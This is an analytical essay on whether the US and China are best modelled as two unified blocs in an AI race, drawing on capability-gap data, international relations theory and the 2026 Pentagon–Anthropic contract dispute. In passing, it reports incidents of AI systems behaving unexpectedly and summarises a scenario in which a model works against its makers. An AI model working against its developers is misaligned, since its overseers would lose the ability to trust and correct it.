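# Whether the United States and China Should Be Modelled as Two Unified Blocs in an AI Race

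## The question and the actors

Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat the United States and China as two competitors in a race, each made up of a government and the companies under its laws. People say, for example, that "China is trying to get around the chip controls", meaning the American rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. "China" here could mean a trader who smuggles servers through a third country for profit, a start-up that rents the same chips in a data centre abroad, or a ministry that subsidises Chinese chip factories so that nobody needs the American product. These people may never have spoken to each other, and their aims can conflict. The start-up wants the best chip it can get, while the ministry may prefer that it buy a worse one made in China. The same problem arises with "the United States", which includes both the department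 that writes the controls and the company that loses sales to them.

A *bloc model* treats a country's government and its AI developers as a single player. A *disaggregated model* treats companies, agencies and governments as separate players with their own aims. The disaggregated model is more realistic, and the dispute is about when the bloc model is accurate enough to use.

### The companies

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until the model does well on large amounts of data. The developers mentioned most often are listed below.

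| Developer | Country | Models | What the company is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Maker of ChatGPT; sells subscriptions and access to its models |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Sells mainly to businesses; argues for tight chip controls |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini | Google's AI laboratory, with headquarters in London |
| Meta | US | Muse | Owner of Facebook and Instagram |
| xAI | US | Grok | Elon Musk's AI company |
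| Alibaba | China | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud group |
| ByteDance | China | Dola-Seed | Owner of TikTok |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan | Owner of the messaging service WeChat |
| DeepSeek | China | R1, V4 | Start-up whose cheap R1 model sent American technology shares down in early 2025 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | Start-up |
| Zhipu, also Z.ai | China | GLM | Start-up with roots in Tsinghua University |
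| MiniMax | China | M2.7 | Start-up in Shanghai |

The list of Chinese companies is longer and less settled than the American one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" and a changing group of dozens in China. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

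One reason is that most of them release their best models for free as *open-weight models*, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and change them. The strongest American models are closed, so customers pay to use them through the developer's own service or a cloud partner's.

Both groups depend on chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones most developers want; Huawei is the best-known Chinese alternative. A developer's computing power, or *compute*, depends on the number and quality of the chips it can use, and more compute has generally meant better models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. For the two countries as a whole, 80,000 Hours put the ratio at roughly 16 to 1.

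Developers that own too few chips rent them from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. These companies want to rent out computing power and Nvidia wants to sell chips, in China as elsewhere, so their business can hurt American developers by helping Chinese rivals.

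A company short of compute can save some of it by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In an essay on the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of illicit, large-scale distillation and gives it as one reason their models come so close to American ones. The newsletter Gradient Flow adds that heavy reliance on distillation limits how capable the imitating model can become.

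### The governments

In Washington, the White House sets overall policy, and its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". The Department of Commerce runs the *export controls*, the rules on which goods companies may sell to whom. Since January 2026 it has reviewed licences for certain advanced chips case by case, as the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026) noted. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese models and compares them with American ones. The Department of Homeland Security looks after the government's networks, and in the autumn of 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from theirs. Congress can write any of these policies into law or overturn them.

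In China, the Communist Party sets the direction and the State Council, its cabinet, turns it into plans. The council's 2017 plan set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how quickly American technology and defence circles took notice. The current "AI+" initiative puts more weight on spreading AI through factories and services. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates what chatbots may tell the public, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handle industrial policy, and the Ministry of Commerce conducts trade talks with the United States, which now include a dialogue on AI.

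Analysts often contrast the two national strategies. According to CSIS, the United States ties its hopes for growth to frontier AI, and above all to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. CSIS says China spends on narrower uses that bring returns sooner. The contrast is a fair description of government documents but fits the companies less well, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that AGI is his company's goal.

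### How far apart the best models are

Any figure for the gap between the two countries in practice measures the gap between two companies. An analyst compares the scores of the best American model and the best Chinese model on some date. To express the gap in months, the analyst counts back from that date to when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

The most familiar figure for the gap between American and Chinese models is 2.7 percent, from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates the ratings from these votes, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503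 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview 1,464.

The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing a single vote. The 39-point difference is the meaningful figure. If 400 points stand for odds of ten to one, as in chess, it corresponds to odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, and voters would prefer the American model in roughly 56 of 100 decided comparisons. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points on the same list, 22 behind Anthropic and 17 ahead of ByteDance, so on this measure OpenAI was closer to its Chinese competitor than to its American one. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

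The gap is wider on measures that draw on harder tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

Epoch AI later estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026, but it compared open-weight models with closed ones from any country. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the figure approximates the national gap. It does so with some error, because some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and some American models are open-weight, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

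*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines one dangerous skill, attacking computer systems. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro perform about as well on it as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

Estimates can differ even for a single model. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own technical paper conceded three to six months, as CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out. Some of this is a matter of method. New models arrive in jumps, and a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. The analyst can count from the American model just above it or from the one just below, or draw smooth trend lines through both series, which is the solution preferred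 by scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the test. When it came out in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and the model had passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text ranking. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested it on cyber tasks, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. In one set of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder, the leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 and Kimi K3 in none.

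Reports from the autumn of 2026 still disagree about the size of the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at a record low of around 3 percent in October. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, which agrees better with the government tests. The best Chinese model is probably about four to nine months behind on demanding work, and much closer in the judgement of people who ask it everyday questions.

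The company behind "the best Chinese model" keeps changing, too. It was ByteDance on Arena in March, probably DeepSeek in April and Moonshot by July. Using a single figure for China means treating whatever its leading company has at the moment as belonging to the whole country. This is partly reasonable for open-weight models, since Zhipu can download what Moonshot publishes, but so can anyone in the United States.

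### The two positions

Those who reason in blocs start from what governments could do. A state can license a developer, forbid a sale or take over a data centre. Such power, held but not yet used, is *latent control*, and it matters most in a crisis, when the stakes of AI would be highest. States would also gain the military benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues along these lines about *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". Beyond that point, he expects projects associated with the party to pull ahead. By comparing US companies with a ruling party, he assumes a good deal about how Chinese developers and the party are related.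 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, drew the opposite lesson from the same two-sided picture, saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts".

The other position starts from the companies that train the models today. A company's nearest rival for customers, staff and chips is often in the same country. On this view, *race dynamics*, the pressure to move faster or with less care because others may get there first, would exist between OpenAI and Anthropic even if China had no AI industry. Companies and governments also do not always want the same pace, at least on the American side. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing.

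People who dislike the word "race" can hold either position. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen objects that the word implies a finish line and a winner with a decisive edge. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence first. Roggeveen doubts that coming first would bring a decisive advantage, which leaves open how many actors are competing.

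The number of actors depends on whether a government has one policy and can direct its developers, whether those developers gain from each other's success, and whether ties within the country outweigh ties across the border. An analyst's predictions depend on that number. If every Chinese developer stopped work tomorrow, an analyst using a bloc model would conclude that the United States had lost its rival and could slow down without being overtaken. An analyst using a disaggregated model would expect little change until somebody restrained all the remaining developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with each other.

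The choice of actors also changes who can make an agreement. If each country is a unified bloc, an agreement needs only the two governments' signatures, and much commentary treated the summits of 2026 this way. If the actors are companies and agencies, a president may sign a promise that he cannot get a developer to keep, and two developers might agree on something that neither government has asked for.

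Finally, policies affect particular organisations. American officials have considered a ban on Chinese AI models, and American companies that use those models would bear a good part of the cost. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all use Chinese models, El Financiero reports, and Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Treating each country as a single bloc captures the harm a ban would do to China but misses the cost to these companies.

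## What it means to treat a country as one actor

### Who "China" is in a sentence

In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that China had made several efforts to preserve its access to AI chips, including smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in its domestic chip industry. One online copy, *AISN #19*, still has this wording. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, wrote to the Center to ask who this "China" was, and published his letter with a commentary as *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (2023). Only the investment came from the government, while smugglers and various companies were responsible for the smuggling and the purchases respectively.

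Sourbut went through the things the writer might have meant. These are the readings that matter most for an AI race:

| "China" stands for | What has to be true | Fit with the newsletter's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Officials smuggled, bought and invested | Normal usage, but false |
| The government as eventual owner | Officials let others go ahead because they expect to seize the gains later | A stretch of the language, and the expectation needs its own argument |
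| The economy as a whole | The country's total supply of chips held up | Closer to the facts, but an economy has no plans and so makes no "efforts" |
| People and organisations in China | Some of them did each of these things | True, with no suggestion of a common purpose |

The choice of reading affects what to expect next. Suppose American officials break up a large smuggling ring. If Chinese officials ran it, they will probably look for another channel, whatever it costs. If a trader ran it for profit, the price of smuggled chips will rise and other traders will decide whether the profit is worth the risk.

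The Center for AI Safety accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage. The corrected version of *AI Safety Newsletter #19* says that Nvidia, an American company, designed a chip just below the US thresholds. The original sentence had described this as China's effort, but it partly reflected Nvidia's wish to keep its Chinese customers. The Center also deleted a sentence saying that the US and China had been competing for these chips for years.

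Commenting on the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen Clare agreed that people assume too much coordination inside countries. He thought they do this more with foreign countries, because an American reader knows about the disagreements behind an American policy but rarely about those behind a Chinese one. But he disputed Sourbut's claim that nations were plainly not "meaningful players" in AI development. He pointed to the export controls, to Chinese semiconductor subsidies that might reach $150 billion, and to the Taiwanese government's provision of half the start-up funding for TSMC, which now manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Sourbut replied that he had never meant to deny such influence, but that governments had acted on whole industries from outside and had little say in what the developers built. He was describing 2023, and the American and Chinese governments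 have both become more involved since.

Another participant defended the reading in which the government is the eventual owner. They asked readers to imagine that the Manhattan Project had never happened and that General Electric had kept experimenting with nuclear fission. Once the company was building bombs to show to the military, they argued, the government would have had to nationalise the work. If AI follows the same path, it hardly matters who owns the laboratories today. This depends on a question Sourbut had already raised: how quickly, completely and coherently could a government take over the AI staff, models and chips in its territory, and when would it want to? A writer who relies on an answer to that question should state it, because readers can't infer it from the word "China".

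### Why theorists treat states as units

International relations scholars call a group a *unitary actor* when they treat it as if it had one set of goals and made one decision at a time. They have argued about this simplification for decades.

The best-known defence of the assumption comes from Kenneth Waltz, who wanted to explain why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. He assumed that states are unitary actors whose only motive is to survive. If a democracy and a dictatorship both arm when a neighbour arms, the cause is probably something they share, such as the lack of any higher authority that could protect them. A theorist looking for that cause has good reason to leave out parliaments and ministries. Waltz accepted that this limits what the theory can explain. Explaining why similarly placed states behave differently requires a theory of foreign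 policy, which has to include what happens inside the state.

This suggests that a bloc model might work for AI where the two countries behave alike. Washington and Beijing both subsidise chip factories at home and worry about depending on the other for technology, and Waltz's kind of theory easily explains that. It is much less useful for explaining the contrast CSIS draws between an American bet on frontier AI and a Chinese preference for narrower uses.

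Treating a country as one actor does not require assuming that it acts sensibly. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer points out that Waltz assumed states often behave foolishly, and argues that this makes the world more competitive than Waltz pictured. An analyst can therefore expect a unitary actor to race even when racing is a mistake. For the same reason, a government's foolish decisions are not evidence that it was divided.

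### Opening up the government

The classic criticism of treating a country as one actor is Allison's (1968) *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The paper calls the unitary, rational nation a "productive shorthand" that obscures as well as reveals. It compares how three models explain the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade.

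In the *rational policy* model, or Model I, the nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads. The analyst works backwards from what the nation did to a goal the action would have served best. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers considered six options, from doing nothing to invading. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to make the missiles operational. An air strike would have killed Russians, and the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. A blockade showed resolve, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and kept any clash in waters where the American navy was far superior. In this model, the United States chose the blockade because it was the best option.

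In the *organisational process* model, or Model II, a government's apparent choice is the output of large organisations following their routines. The analyst asks which organisations produced it and which procedures they already had. Allison wrote that political leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" such organisations. In the *bureaucratic politics* model, or Model III, the action results from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

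Allison illustrated the difference with chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one person is making them and trying to win. After several games, the observer may notice that a black rook's moves led to the loss of a black knight, and that black gained nothing except that the rook became the main defender of its side of the board. Such moves would make more sense if several players with their own ambitions shared control of the black pieces.

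Assuming that a country is one actor can create the puzzle that the assumption is supposed to solve. In the 1960s American analysts asked what objective could lead the Soviet Union to build expensive missile defences while it was seeking better relations with Washington. This is only puzzling if the same decision-maker chose both. American AI policy raises a similar question, because the government says it wants to win the race but also licenses sales of advanced chips to China. An analyst using Model I will look for a strategy that explains both, perhaps to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. One using Model III will ask who won which argument in Washington. Either explanation could be right, but an analyst who uses only Model I will always find a strategy, even if there was none.

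The Cuban missile crisis was also a hard case for Allison's argument. He described a crisis decision by a small group under ultimate threat as the case most favourable to the rational policy model, and one of Kennedy's advisers remembered the group as "fifteen individuals on our own, representing the President". People who expect governments to take charge of AI in an emergency have similar circumstances in mind, and they have a point. But Kennedy was choosing among actions the armed forces could carry out on his order, whereas a president who took over an AI company would depend on engineers who could resign.

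*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all three need substantial reformulation. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* found that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis and left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. The models are more useful as sets of questions to ask about a government than as theories that yield firm predictions.

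### Agreements between divided countries

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, examined how internal division affects international negotiations. In his model, a national leader plays a *two-level game*, negotiating with foreign counterparts and also with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. A move that is sensible in one negotiation can be ruinous in the other.

Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to work towards 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that the foreigners were demanding but had been unable to get it through alone. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on the United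 States over oil. Describing the summit as a trade of concessions among three countries leaves out these internal divisions. Putnam proposed using the plural pronoun "they" for "the state" when it means the central decision-makers.

Putnam's main tool is the *win-set*, the set of agreements that a leader could get accepted at home. Two leaders can make a lasting agreement only if it lies in both win-sets. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it also helps a leader bargain, because the leader can truthfully say that a worse deal would be rejected at home. Acceptance at home does not require a vote or a democracy. Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and a trade union can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate.

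By the same reasoning, AI developers could make an agreement on AI fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that Washington and Beijing discuss a pause in training new models. Beijing thinks a pause of under four months is pointless, and the White House would accept up to six. A bloc model predicts a pause of between four and six months. But if American developers would tolerate three months at most and the White House cannot compel them, the win-sets no longer overlap. If the president signs anyway, he will break his promise without wanting to, which Putnam calls *involuntary defection*. Beijing might find this hard to tell from cheating.

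Putnam called the two-level game a metaphor, not yet a theory, and *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on those talks to challenge it. Putnam's distinction between leaders who will not keep a promise and leaders who cannot is still useful, even if the rest of his account needs revision.

The bloc model of an AI race simplifies more than Waltz did. Waltz treated the parts of a state as one actor, and many of those parts are used to taking orders from the top. The bloc model also includes companies in that actor, though they have their own owners, customers and plans. Someone could therefore accept everything Waltz wrote about states and still reject the bloc model.

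### Being an agent and being modelled as one

The claim that a country *is* an agent neither implies nor follows from the claim that an analyst can usefully model it as one. Economists often model millions of shoppers as a single representative consumer, although nobody believes this consumer exists. Conversely, a smoker who is trying to quit is one agent, but some economists model such a person as two selves, one who plans and one who gives in.

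The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain what the first claim would require in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent if it has something that works as beliefs and something that works as aims, and can act on the two together. It must also keep its attitudes reasonably consistent, which ordinary voting does not guarantee. Suppose three government departments vote on a chip sale, and each will approve it only if the sale is both safe and good for American industry.

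| | Is it safe? | Is it good for industry? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Department B | Yes | No | No |
| Department C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each department's views are consistent, but a majority finds that the sale meets each requirement and a majority also rejects the sale. The departments could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two requirements and approving the sale if it meets both. They would then approve a sale that two of the three oppose. A group that decides this way can hold a position that most of its members reject, which is part of why List and Pettit regard group agents as more than a figure of speech. The political scientist Alexander Wendt likewise argues that states really are persons, against colleagues who regard the idea as a convenient fiction.

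OpenAI is an agent by List and Pettit's standard, and the American government is one most of the time. The government, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together are not a single agent, because they have no procedure for making their plans consistent. The Communist Party might provide such a procedure in China, but whether it does so for AI is an empirical question.

The modelling claim is weaker, because it requires only that a bloc model give nearly the same answer as a more detailed model to the question at hand. One way to check is to imagine moving chips, money and researchers between a country's companies and agencies while keeping the totals fixed. This would hardly change a forecast of how much electricity Chinese data centres will need in 2030, but it could completely change a forecast of whether a Chinese developer will postpone a release after a bad safety test, because that decision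 depends on who is in charge and which competitor is close behind.

The model also has to predict correctly how the country responds when circumstances change, because policy advice relies on those predictions. In Allison's Model I, a nation becomes less likely to choose an option as the option's disadvantages for the nation grow. But a policy seldom harms everyone in a country equally. Tighter chip controls hurt a Chinese start-up but bring Huawei customers, so the two will respond differently.

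Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who worked in a tradition that treats states as unitary. They found that the top decision-makers were not united in half of the crises. They concluded that understanding the internal bargaining significantly improves predictions of the outcome, especially of the least that each side would accept. This is a poor record for the unitary assumption, since one would expect it to do well in crises, but it is still consistent with the assumption being adequate about half the time.

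### The conditions of unity

A simple bloc model of an AI race gives each country one decision about how fast to go, one aim, one level of capability to which all its developers contribute, and a border that separates it from the other player. For the model to be accurate, each of these simplifications has to correspond to something in the real country. That gives four *conditions of unity*:

1. The government can direct developers. It can make them speed up, slow down, share their work or stop, soon enough to matter. Latent control counts if the government could use it in time.
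2. The government has one policy. Its departments, legislature and leaders want compatible things from developers, or somebody settles their disagreements before they act.
3. Developers of one country gain from each other's success. If one of them improves its models, the others are better off, or at least no worse off.
4. Ties within the country outweigh ties across the border. Money, chips, staff and research move mostly among the country's own organisations, so a gain or loss for its developers stays largely at home.

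None of the writers above proposes these four as a set, and they are only a way to sort the arguments. Each is a matter of degree, and one can partly make up for another. A government with firm control and a single policy could make bitter competitors work together, as wartime governments have done. Companies that all profit from a joint project may act as one without being ordered to.

A country can meet some of the conditions and fail others. In a dispute over textile exports, Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise he could not keep, which Putnam gives as an example of failed ratification. Sato had a policy but could not impose it. The opposite problem arises when a government has ample legal power over an industry but its departments cannot agree on how to use it.

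Companies in the same country can also have close ties without sharing each other's gains. In the discussion of Sourbut's post, Ben Millwood observed that American AI companies are subject to the same or similar courts, have fewer language barriers between them and employ people who know each other socially. They should therefore find it easier to work with each other than with Alibaba. But Google would probably gain more if Microsoft failed than if Alibaba did. Millwood suggested thinking of the American companies as "simultaneously closer friends and closer enemies". Sourbut had made a related point about market share, and thought that even close friendship would not justify lumping the companies together with their government.

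### Two cases outside AI

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, came close to meeting all four conditions. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran it with the president's backing. The government paid for the plants and was their only customer. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Secrecy kept most of Congress and most departments from having a policy on the bomb. Some scientists objected, and in July 1945 Leo Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it did not change the decision.

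The contractors also had reason to want each other to succeed. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, different companies ran plants that enriched uranium by different methods, and in 1945 engineers began using the methods in sequence. Union Carbide's plant sent partly enriched uranium to Tennessee Eastman's, so Tennessee Eastman's job became easier when Union Carbide's plant worked better. The two companies also had no private market in which to compete for customers.

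The condition about borders held less well. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, so the bloc included more than the United States. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union. An analyst could have treated the project as a single player when estimating how soon America would have a bomb, but the same model would have given a bad estimate of how soon the Soviet Union would follow.

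Boeing and Airbus are a more surprising success for the bloc model. Washington does not tell Boeing which airliners to build, and Airbus counts the governments of France, Germany and Spain among its shareholders. But a familiar textbook example in trade economics treats the rivalry as a game between America and Europe. Suppose the market has room for only one maker of a new jet. A company that builds it alone earns 100, and if both build it, each loses 5. Boeing has a head start, so Airbus would normally stay out. Then European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 25 if it builds. Airbus now gains 20 even if Boeing builds too, so it will build in any case. Knowing this, Boeing withdraws. Airbus earns 125 including the subsidy, and Europe is better off by 100 after paying the 25.

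The two-player version works here even if neither government controls its company, because each side has only one. Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, so its gains don't come at the expense of an American competitor. If Europe had a second manufacturer, Airbus might earn part of its 100 at that company's expense. Europe's gain would then be smaller than Airbus's, and the subsidy might not be worth paying.

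The same model does worse on tariffs. Airbus assembles jets in Alabama, fits many of its aircraft with American engines, and sells to American airlines. When the United States put a tariff on imported Airbus aircraft in 2019, as part of a long dispute over subsidies, Delta Air Lines opposed it. Officials at first exempted aircraft parts, which spared the Alabama factory. A model with two blocs treats the tariff as one side acting against the other, which does little to explain Delta's objection or the exemption.

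American AI developers compete with each other for users and staff, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single customer and Boeing has no domestic rivals. Someone will therefore have to make the developers act as one player, and the obvious candidate is the federal government.

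## How far Washington can direct American developers

People who treat Washington and the American developers as a single player rarely claim that the president runs OpenAI today. They argue from latent control, and expect him to take charge once the stakes are high enough. The argument needs four premises:

1. The government will come to see AI as decisive for national power.
2. It has the legal power to take charge of the developers, or can get it quickly.
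3. It will use that power early enough to matter.
4. The developers will comply.

Small doubts add up in an argument like this. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41 percent sure of the conclusion.

### Two forecasts of a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in "The Project" (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence would matter as much to national security as the atomic bomb did, and that no government would leave it to a San Francisco start-up. In his view, a start-up could not protect its models from Chinese spies and had no tested chain of command for using them.

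Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, without soldiers occupying the laboratories, so his forecast relies less on legal power and more on the companies' willingness to take part.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the government a slower and less complete role. In this scenario, Chinese spies steal a model from OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American industry. The White House tightens security at the company but leaves it privately owned. When a leak reveals that a newer model may be working against its makers, officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but gives up the idea when employees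 protest. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so nobody can call his forecast wrong yet. But the first serious clash between Washington and a developer was over the wording of a contract, not stolen models or superintelligence.

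### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, is the obvious law for directing a company. It lets the president make a company accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025.

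The act works best when the government wants more of something that a company already sells. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may turn down an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained to refuse less is a new product. The government could reply that it wants the same model under a different contract, and no court has settled the point.

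Taking over a company would be harder. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 without using that power, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. President Wilson ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 under a law that Congress had passed in 1916. Nationalising a developer would therefore probably require new legislation. That need not take long, since Congress passed the Defense Production Act within eleven weeks of the outbreak of war in Korea.

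Officials have three other tools, none of which involves ordering anyone to produce anything:

| Tool | What officials can do | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Choose suppliers and set the terms of government contracts | The company can decline the contract |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Keep a company's products out of sensitive government systems, including those that contractors supply | The company's other business |
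| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive a technology, even inside the United States | Use by Americans |

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2026 the government used all three of these tools against Anthropic and also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The fullest public account of the contract dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested.

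American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition was only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor change a model once the Pentagon had it.

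In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on weapons that act on their own. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

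Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the department without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

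Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

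Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was potentially far more damaging than the loss of a $200 million agreement. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If they had taken the ban literally, they would have had to choose between the two customers, and Anthropic might have lost the computing power it needs to train its models. A government able to enforce such a ban would have little need for the Defense Production Act, because few developers could risk refusing its demands.

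Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian departments obeyed by cancelling their contracts or blocking access to Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

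Hegseth had relied on two similar-sounding statutes, a 2010 law covering the Pentagon's national security systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court on 9 March, and the courts reached different conclusions.

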